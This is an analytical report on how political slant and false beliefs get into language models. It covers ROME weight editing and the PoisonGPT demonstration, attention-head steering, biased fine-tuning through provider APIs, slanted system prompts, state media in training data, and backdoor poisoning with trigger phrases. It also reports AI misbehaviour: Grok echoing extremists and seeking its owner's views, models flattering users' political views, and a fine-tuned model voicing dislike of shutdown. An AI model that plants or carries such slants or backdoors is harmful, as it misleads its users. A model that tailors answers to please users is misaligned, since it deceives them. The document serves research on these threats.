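ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits a single matrix in a language model. It relies on the finding that certain matrices work partly like lookup tables. When the model reads a subject's name, one such matrix, W, takes a list of numbers, k, that represents the subject and returns another list, v, from which later layers draw facts about that subject.

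ROME begins by choosing the layer to edit and recording the k that the subject produces there. It then searches for a new list, v*, that would make the model give the desired answer. Finally, it calculates a new matrix:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

If the input is k, the added term equals v* − Wk, so the new matrix returns v*. For any other input, the size of the change depends on how much that input overlaps with u. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to choose a u that overlaps as little as possible with common inputs, so most other answers stay the same.

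The added term is a rank-one change, meaning one column multiplied by one row. In GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion weights, each of these matrices has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, or 67 million entries. The column and row that determine the edit contain 20,480 numbers in total.

In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, the security company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The company inserted only this one false fact and announced what it had done. The demonstration showed that an outsider could edit a model and distribute it under a misleading name, but changing one fact is much narrower than giving a model a political slant.

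In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested editing more systematically. They planted falsehoods in five models with seven or eight billion weights and asked about each falsehood in three ways. After editing a model to say that vaccines contain microchips, for instance, they asked what vaccines contain, reworded the question, and asked what "immunizations" contain. When they used the editing method ROME to plant everyday falsehoods in Llama 3 8B, the model gave the planted answer to 90% of the direct questions, 70% of the reworded ones and 72% of those that used another name for the subject. For obscure scientific falsehoods, the figures were 52%, 47% and 29%. Alpaca 7B gave the planted answer to only 45% of direct questions, even for everyday falsehoods.

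The team also tried fine-tuning a single layer on the falsehood and, separately, putting the falsehood in the prompt. Prompting often scored highest, but it doesn't change the weights, so sharing the model file doesn't spread the falsehood.

### Whether one biased edit spreads

Chen, Huang and colleagues then planted stereotypes, such as the claim that people who struggle with maths are women. Their test questions describe two people and give no basis for choosing between them, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For example, one question describes a girl and a boy joining a maths class and asks which of them performs poorly. Llama 3 8B gave the stereotyped answer to 44% of the direct questions about gender before editing and to 92% after a ROME edit. In other models, rewording the questions often weakened the effect. Vicuna 7B gave the planted answer to 96% of direct questions but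 to only 24% of reworded ones.

More surprisingly, they claim that one such edit makes a model more biased in general. They edited Llama 3 8B with one biased sentence at a time, using five sentences for each type of bias, and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as biased, before editing and after ROME edits of three types.

| Type of question | Before | After a gender edit | After a race edit | After a disability edit |
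|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 74.4 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 60.7 | 43.0 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 69.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

A single sentence about women appeared to raise bias on questions about race by more than 20 percentage points, an effect Chen, Huang and colleagues call catastrophic. Because of how answers were scored, the increase may only mean that the model gave definite answers more often. Under the grading instructions in Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), a longer version of the same paper, GPT-4 counted an answer as unbiased only if it suggested that the question had no definite answer. Any other answer counted as biased, even one that contradicted the stereotype by naming the boy rather than the girl as the weaker pupil.

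Each edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer. If the edits only made the model more likely to guess, its score would rise across unrelated subjects even without any new prejudice. The results of the disability edits fit this explanation better than the paper's own. Those edits raised the scores for gender, race and sexual orientation but lowered the score for disability, the subject of the planted sentences. Counting how often the guesses matched the stereotype would help show which explanation is right.

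The results also depended heavily on which sentence the team planted, and the dataset has only 25 to 27 questions for each type of bias. After the gender edits, scores on race questions had a standard deviation of 11.6 points across the five sentences. Fine-tuning a single layer gave a standard deviation of 21.8 points for the same comparison.

There is good evidence that editing can plant a particular stereotype, at least for questions close to the planted wording, but much weaker evidence that the stereotype spreads. Wide side effects would have drawbacks for an attacker as well as benefits. Youssef and colleagues think editing is attractive because it leaves other answers alone, and an edit that made a model guess about everyone's race and religion would not do that. However, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two tests of general knowledge changed by less than one percentage point after the bias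 edits.

### Steering attention heads

An outsider can also shift a model's politics without changing any weights. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose activity differs between liberal and conservative text. They ran 1,280 passages of each kind through the model and trained a separate simple classifier on each head's output. The best classifier distinguished the two kinds with 90% accuracy. Most of the informative heads were in the middle and later layers.

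They then selected the 256 most informative heads, a quarter of the total, and calculated each head's average activity on liberal text and on conservative text. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and adding or subtracting a multiple of it from the head's output pushes the model toward one political side or the other. They scaled the push to each head's normal variation and multiplied it by a strength setting, 25 in the main test.

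In English, the model's average position on the Political Compass moved as intended under all 11 wordings of the instructions. The directions, which came only from English text, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the model represents political leaning similarly across languages, so an outsider would not need separate data for each.

Pushing the model left or right also reduced the number of usable answers. At the main setting, a push to the left raised the average number of refusals and irrelevant replies in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, out of 62 propositions. In Romanian, a push to the right raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. English answers were barely affected. A Turkish user would soon notice that the model failed to answer about half of such questions, and a compass score based on the remaining answers means little.

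This method needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed service don't have. The version Gurgurov and colleagues used also works only while the altered program is running, so it would suit a business that offers a chatbot built on an open-weight model better than someone who uploads files for others to run. A later paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), is also about finding and steering a partisan direction inside a model.

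### When neutral training moves the score

The steering result relies entirely on the Political Compass, and *PoliTune* relies on it in part. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt such evidence. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune four open-weight models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model separately on eight datasets, grouped into four pairs of one political and one non-political dataset.

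| Task | Neutral dataset | Political dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with chatbots about politics |
| Answering questions | Mathematics problems | Political question-and-answer sessions |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

The team then gave the original and fine-tuned models the test under ten wordings and several technical settings, for 2,693 completed tests. Four models, four tasks and two axes gave 32 comparisons for each kind of data. According to the team's summary, neutral data shifted the score significantly in 26 of them and political data in 24. Some of the neutral shifts were large. On an economic axis from −10 to 10, mathematics problems moved Llama 3's average by 3.2 points, while political questions and answers moved it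 by 0.4. A second questionnaire, 8 Values, gave similar results overall.

Kamal and colleagues' figures don't support their broad conclusion that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the outcome. They counted how often a shift reached statistical significance, which doesn't measure the size of the shift. In three of the four tasks, political data moved Gemma's social score by 1.8 to 2.0 points, while neutral data moved it by 0.4 to 0.9. The models trained on the two kinds of data also often differed significantly from each other, which would be odd if content had no effect.

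The number of tasks that show a shift also depends on the significance threshold. Neutral data shifted Gemma's social score in three of the four tasks at the usual 5% level, but in only one at the stricter 1% level, which the paper uses elsewhere. Political data shifted it in three tasks at either level.

This experiment also differs from a deliberate attempt to slant a model because Kamal and colleagues chose their political datasets for their subject, not because they argued for one side. A collection of news articles from the left, the right and the centre wouldn't obviously push a model in any one direction. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change a compass score for reasons unrelated to politics, but it doesn't test whether fine-tuning on a thousand answers from one party's point of view would move a model towards that party.

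A before-and-after shift on the Political Compass is weak evidence by itself, because training on neutral text may also move a model's score. If a model moves three points to the right after training on conservative posts, a researcher can't tell how much of the shift came from the conservatism without also training the same model on a neutral set of similar size and style. Chen, He and colleagues ran a version of this check when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a general-purpose dataset alone, and its answers moved to the left. Their test used open-ended answers rather than the compass, so the problem isn't limited to questionnaires.

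Training a model in opposite directions provides a better test. Chen, He and colleagues used the same topics, author and length limit for both sides, so the general effects of fine-tuning should be similar in both. Yet Llama 2 scored −0.94 on the economy after training on left-leaning answers about race and +0.68 after training on right-leaning ones. The general effects of fine-tuning can't easily explain a gap that wide. This is the most reliable result, subject to the doubts about GPT-4 as a grader and about prompts that invite the model to take sides. *PoliTune* also moved models in both directions, and its direct questions about parties and politicians don't depend on the compass. But its left-leaning and right-leaning posts came from different websites and differed in more than their politics.

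The steering experiment passes part of the same test, because the same heads moved the score left or right depending on the sign of the push. Gurgurov and colleagues also describe a study by Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), which found that steering attention heads shifted the models' ideology as measured on DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places members of the US Congress by their votes. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one questionnaire.

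This problem doesn't affect the editing results, since a tester can check directly whether a model says that vaccines contain microchips. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its help-desk records could unintentionally shift the model's political compass score, so a difference in score between a derivative and its original doesn't prove that anyone tried to slant the derivative.

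## Whether closed models keep outsiders out

Editing a fact or steering attention heads requires access to a model's weights or internal activity, so outsiders can't use either method on a closed model. But they can introduce bias in other ways. Customers can pay to fine-tune some closed models, and businesses write the system prompts for the chatbots they build on them. Anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect for training, and users can fill an assistant's stored memory with their own prejudices. A fine-tuned version affects only one customer's users, while text in the training data can affect everyone who uses the model.

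### Fine-tuning through the provider

A customer fine-tunes a closed model by uploading a file of example conversations. The provider screens the file and runs the training on its own servers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used OpenAI's service to test whether training on mild, one-sided answers about economics could slant GPT-4.1 on other subjects.

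Graham and colleagues wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one in three ways. The right-leaning answers stressed incentives, efficiency and government failures, the left-leaning ones stressed inequality and market failures, and the balanced ones resembled a textbook. They told Claude to avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moralising about fairness or freedom. After checking that every answer was factually defensible and kept to economics, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. All three sets passed OpenAI's screening. Each answer is reasonable by itself, so a filter for harmful content would not flag it.

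The first row of the table gives the average shift on ten topics outside economics, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 scored those answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a minus sign means a move to the right.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 before | After right-leaning answers | After balanced answers | After left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on ten other topics | – | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
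| Left-leaning picks in 159 forced choices | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| Closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans on Pew survey questions | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass, economic axis (−10 is left) | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Extremity on hard-right prompts (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Extremity on hard-left prompts (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
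| School maths problems answered correctly | 94.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 94.5% |

The shift appeared on all ten topics. After right-leaning training, it was largest on criminal justice (−0.32) and smallest on cultural taste (−0.13). Answers on everyday subjects also shifted, including consumer choices (−0.18) and food and drink (−0.11). Answers to a separate control set, with questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

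GPT-4.1 may not judge its own retrained copies reliably, so Graham and colleagues had three other models rescore the answers. The shifts those models found correlated with those GPT-4.1 found at about 0.98. The forced-choice test needs no judge, but its first version always listed the right-leaning option first. Right-leaning training had strengthened the model's tendency to pick the first option, so this order exaggerated its measured shift by about 11 percentage points. The figures in the table average the results from both orders.

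Training on balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, though by less on most measures, so some of the rightward shift seems to come from training on academic economics of any kind. On the Political Compass, the balanced answers moved it further right than the right-leaning answers did, and results like this led Kamal and colleagues to distrust that test. The safest comparison is between the right-leaning and left-leaning versions, because the same author answered the same questions for both. The two versions ended up 0.40 apart on the judges' scale and 44 percentage points apart on the forced choices.

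The extreme answers are harder to attribute to ideology. Graham and colleagues gave each model 85 prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left views. Right-leaning training tripled the extremity score on the hard-right prompts, but balanced training raised it just as much. The right-leaning version also scored slightly higher on the hard-left prompts than on the hard-right ones. Fine-tuning on academic prose may simply have made the model more likely to go along with a loaded question. The left-leaning version's results better support an ideological effect, since it scored 0.37 on the hard-left prompts, compared with 0.22 for the balanced version.

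An ordinary quality check would miss all of this, because accuracy on the maths problems changed by half a percentage point at most. A business could also produce such a slant without meaning to. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 50 answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant who tended to treat workplace problems as systemic. The model moved left about 90% as far as it did after training on the left-leaning economics answers. Human-written text also had an effect. A set of 147 questions and answers from the websites of right-leaning think tanks moved the average by −0.07, and 92 from left-leaning ones moved it by +0.11. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal number of everyday and programming questions, the leftward shift halved and the rightward one nearly disappeared.

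The effect was weaker in the replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model. The right-leaning set moved its answers by −0.04, the left-leaning set by +0.09, and the balanced control set by −0.06, so only the left-leaning result clearly differs from the control in the intended direction. GPT-3.5 also shifted more than Llama 2 in the experiment by Chen, He and colleagues. Neither comparison shows that closed models are easier to slant, because the models differ in size and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them.

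A customer who pays to fine-tune a closed model changes only their own version of it. People who open ChatGPT still get OpenAI's own model, so the customer has to attract users to a separate product, much as someone who uploads an altered open model has to attract downloads. But the provider of a closed model can switch off the fine-tuned version.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning on its own platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access in July, and the remaining customers can't start new training from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

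### System prompts written by businesses

A business that builds a chatbot on a closed model can slant it through the system prompt, without any training. Graham and colleagues provide some evidence of how well this works, although they were testing what fine-tuning adds. They gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt containing five examples from a training set and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics.

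On economics, the five examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples moved the answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning. On other topics, right-leaning examples had almost no effect (−0.08 to +0.07), while left-leaning ones moved the answers by roughly 0.13 to 0.19, close to the 0.17 to 0.25 from fine-tuning. The paper's general conclusion that fine-tuning shifts answers much more than prompting therefore depends mostly on the right-leaning set.

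Another prompt had GPT-4.1 act as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. This changed the tone of its answers a lot, but changed its underlying views less coherently. None of these prompts specified a political side, though, and a business that wanted a partisan chatbot could specify one. A side experiment in the same study suggests that direct instructions have a strong effect. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious, and the trained model then expressed 20 related attitudes, such as disliking shutdown, 31.5% of the time on average. Putting ten examples in the prompt gave 27.4%, and telling the original model to pretend to be conscious gave 82.3%. Pretending to be conscious is different from taking a political side, but it would be surprising if direct instructions had no effect on the model's politics.

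Providers of closed models allow some third-party bias. Anthropic lets API customers configure Claude to reflect their own values, so a think tank's openly free-market assistant may not break any rules. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, however, the provider receives the system prompt with every request, so it can technically read the prompt and suspend the customer.

A provider can't always tell from the prompt alone whether it is a problem. An instruction to recommend one company's products is ordinary marketing in that company's own shop, but a hidden bias in a chatbot that presents itself as an independent adviser. The provider would also need to know what users have been told about the product. In either case the slant affects only that product's users, whereas a change to the developer's own system prompt, such as those xAI has made to Grok, affects everyone who uses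 the app.

### State-controlled text in the training data

Governments can influence a closed model without being its customers, by filling the web with text that developers collect for training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports five studies that trace this influence for China and a sixth that looks for the same pattern in other countries.

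Researchers took about 531,000 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

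Developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' answers. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the state material, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

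The team tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web pages. All three made the model's answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China a democratic country.

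Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain closed models in this way, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated GPT-3.5's answers into one language and showed them in unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI judged the answers, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern was the same for real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. These percentages show how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but the difference could be slight each time.

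The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often models described its government more favourably in its own language than in English. The models in the paper are now old, but Messing, a co-author, has rerun the main tests on current ones. Every current model still gives more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers is −0.89. DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in both languages, and comparing answers across languages can't reveal a slant that is present in both.

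The comparison also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, because English text has its own biases. People who write in Chinese may also hold warmer views of China for reasons other than propaganda. The Llama experiment partly answers this objection, since scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. Their explanation doesn't require any intention to influence AI, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional.

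In a *Fortune* article, Osmonbekov (2026) links these results to a test by Meta's Oversight Board. The Board asked ten commercial models for material that criticised political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. The test is weaker evidence about training text, because refusals may come from a developer's caution. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always cited criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, while the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi. Whatever its cause, the problem affects both open and closed models, and some developers have avoided it.

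### Planting a small number of documents

A state can publish millions of articles, but an individual could slant a model through its training text only if far fewer were enough. People often cite one experiment as proof that they are. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

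Souly and colleagues trained models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to express an opinion. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random fragments of words. The models behaved normally without the trigger. In a second experiment, the researchers resumed the training of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They chose gibberish and language switching partly because both are easy to measure during pre-training. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

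Hardly anything else in the training text contains the trigger phrase, so little contradicts the poisoned documents. A political slant would have to appear without a trigger, on subjects the training text already covers at length, so 250 articles against the minimum wage would compete with all the other training text about wages. The figure of 250 may be a better guide for an obscure person or a new product, where there is little other text, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

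Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to slant. They first estimated how much text from website comments would reach a training set. In a sample of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced those comments in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters.

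Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%. Someone who wanted 250 planted comments in the final dataset would have to try posting on nearly 200,000 pages, which automated software could manage. Moderators and login requirements would raise that number.

Graf and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that included short passages favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models came to prefer statements that favoured the chosen company. Post-training removed much of this preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training text, was about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model. So someone could plant a commercial preference through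 web comments, but there is no good evidence yet that a few hundred would noticeably slant a leading model.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A claim in normal prose looks like any other sentence, so rewriting that stops a crude backdoor may still let bias through.

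### Prejudice in stored memory

Some assistants store past conversations and retrieve relevant parts before answering. They can therefore retrieve a user's prejudiced remark when making a later decision. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three closed models, three open-weight models and three memory systems. Each simulated user asked 100 exam questions. Another model had added a prejudice to up to 30% of them, on average, for example by having the user blame a setback at work on some group's supposed failings.

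After every 20 questions, the assistants scored imaginary people who differed only in race, gender or another trait, for instance by predicting their salaries. Ma and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, so a model that treats all groups alike scores zero.

The closed models, especially GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, changed little over the 100 questions. Most of the open-weight models became more biased, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was affected much less than DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models make less use of information retrieved from memory, and that commercial developers put more effort into safety training.

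The closed models' advantage also depended on the memory software. At the highest dose, DeepSeek's bias rose by 5.65 points with one system and Claude 3 Haiku's by 0.72. With another system, DeepSeek's rose by 2.31 and Claude's by 2.43. Six models are too few to separate the effect of being closed from the effects of size and training, and publishing a model's weights would not in itself make it more suggestible.

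When Ma and colleagues planted one type of prejudice, bias of the other types rose in about 70% of cases. They roughly halved the drift by having a second model label biased memories before the assistant used them. This worked for both DeepSeek and Claude when DeepSeek did the labelling, but Llama 3.2 3B was mostly too weak to do it. In a personal assistant, the prejudice would mainly affect answers to the person who supplied it. It would become third-party bias if several people shared the assistant, for example if one recruiter's remarks affected the scores that a colleague later saw.

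### What a provider can close

A closed provider has some control over three of these routes. It can withdraw fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing, suspend a business whose system prompt breaks its rules, and check stored memories before the model uses them. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies that other people run. But this control helps only against a slant the provider recognises and objects to. For example, OpenAI's screening let through economics answers that shifted a model's views on criminal justice.

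Closed models have no comparable protection against slanted training text. Developers of both closed and open models can filter or rewrite the text they collect. If a developer publishes the training data, outsiders can at least search it for copied propaganda, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. Slanted training text also has the widest reach, because it affects the model that every customer uses. Closed services prevent a stranger from altering the weights and passing the file on, which is the main attack in the tampering view. They don't prevent a government that controls most of the news in a language from slanting the training text, and here the evidence favours the common-text view.

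## Slant set by the developers themselves

Keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent slant introduced by its own developer, whether intentionally or not. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how positively the models portrayed each person. The portrayals differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West. Models from the United States also differed from one another on progressive values. The differences among American models are evidence against the view that slant comes from common training text, since their developers all train heavily on the English-language web. But comparing finished models can't show which differences the developers intended.

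### Grok in 2025

The best-documented case of a developer changing a closed model's politics is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, so the effects of a new prompt can become public within hours.

In February 2025, users who read Grok 3's displayed reasoning found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

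On 14 May, Grok began answering X users' questions about subjects such as baseball with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white farmers there face organised extermination. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees changing them without review and monitor the bot around the clock.

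Because of that promise, outsiders could read the instructions xAI added for Grok in early July, which were to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it apologised, but blamed outdated code rather than that line. It said the code, active for 16 hours, had instructed Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending politically correct people, which led it to echo extremist users. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared exchange Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself.

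The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison looked at its system prompt and found no instruction to search for them. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for those of its company or Musk. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. If its explanation is right, a model can favour its owner's views without being instructed to.

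The instructions are well documented, but the motives behind them mostly aren't. Ball and Hackemann describe the South Africa replies as a deliberate realignment of Grok to Musk's agenda. Their account is plausible because Musk has promoted similar claims about South Africa, but xAI called the change a breach of its policies, and outsiders can't check who made it. The evidence of intent is better for the July prompt. xAI published those lines as its own, and Musk announced that he would fix answers he disagreed with on subjects including birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders.

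According to xAI's account of the February incident, one employee changed what a closed model told its users by editing a line of its prompt. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice such changes, but it doesn't show them what other code or training affects the answers.

### Different answers for different users

A developer's choices can also affect whom a model agrees with. In a preregistered experiment published in September 2026, Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question about the topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. The users differed only in their views. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

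Timoneda accessed the three closed systems through their developers' programming interfaces and ran the three open-weight systems on local machines, without the filters that a developer's app may add. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers, although both were also among the systems tested. They agreed on 94% of classifications, and the main findings held when either judge was used alone.

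The table shows the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that set out both sides without endorsing one counts as taking no position, so a high no-position figure doesn't mean that the system wouldn't discuss abortion.

| System | Weights | Answers taking no position | Lowest and highest average position, by type of user | Users who got a position less often |
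|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Conservatives, slightly |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 92% | Too few answers for most users | Everyone except strong conservatives |
| Grok 4.3 | Closed | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conservatives |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Open | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conservatives |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 100% | None | No difference |

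OpenAI and Anthropic both claim to be neutral, but their models treated liberal and conservative users differently. GPT-5.5 told liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives, sometimes a liberal one and sometimes a conservative one, compared with about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

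Most of the averages rest on few answers, because most systems rarely took a position. Claude's come from 65 answers and Grok's from 122. When Timoneda filled in the missing answers in whatever way most weakened each result, only GPT's tendency to move towards the user on abortion held up.

On climate change, four of the six systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it took their side outright. Timoneda attributes the drop to accommodation, but accommodation can't explain all of it, because Grok's score also fell, to 8.35, with users who strongly accepted the evidence. All six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with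 it.

Every system moved towards the user's taste in pizza, which shows that the models are able to agree with people. Timoneda concludes from this that their restraint on politics is a policy the developer chose. But general training in caution could have the same effect, even if nobody at Google decided that Gemma should never take a side on abortion.

Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, with conversations saved from Grok 3 in February. On abortion, Grok 3 had moved towards both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives, averaging 3.58 with moderate ones and 0.83 with strong ones, but gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. If answers without a position count as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so a single score would show little of the change.

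The Grok 3 data weren't preregistered, and only GPT-5.5 judged the comparison. The change fits Musk's stated aims, but Timoneda says outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it. They also can't repeat the test, because Grok 3 is no longer available to query. Tests of the three open-weight models can be repeated, which supports the transparency view.

### Political censorship in models from China

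Developers can slant open-weight models too. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four models from China and five from the United States on 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Seven of the models date from 2023 and two from 2025.

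When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu think this may be because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American models' range. One model from China described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu treat such inventions as a sign of censorship. The inventions could also be ordinary errors by a model trained on little text about Liu, though censorship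 of the web would be one reason for the shortage.

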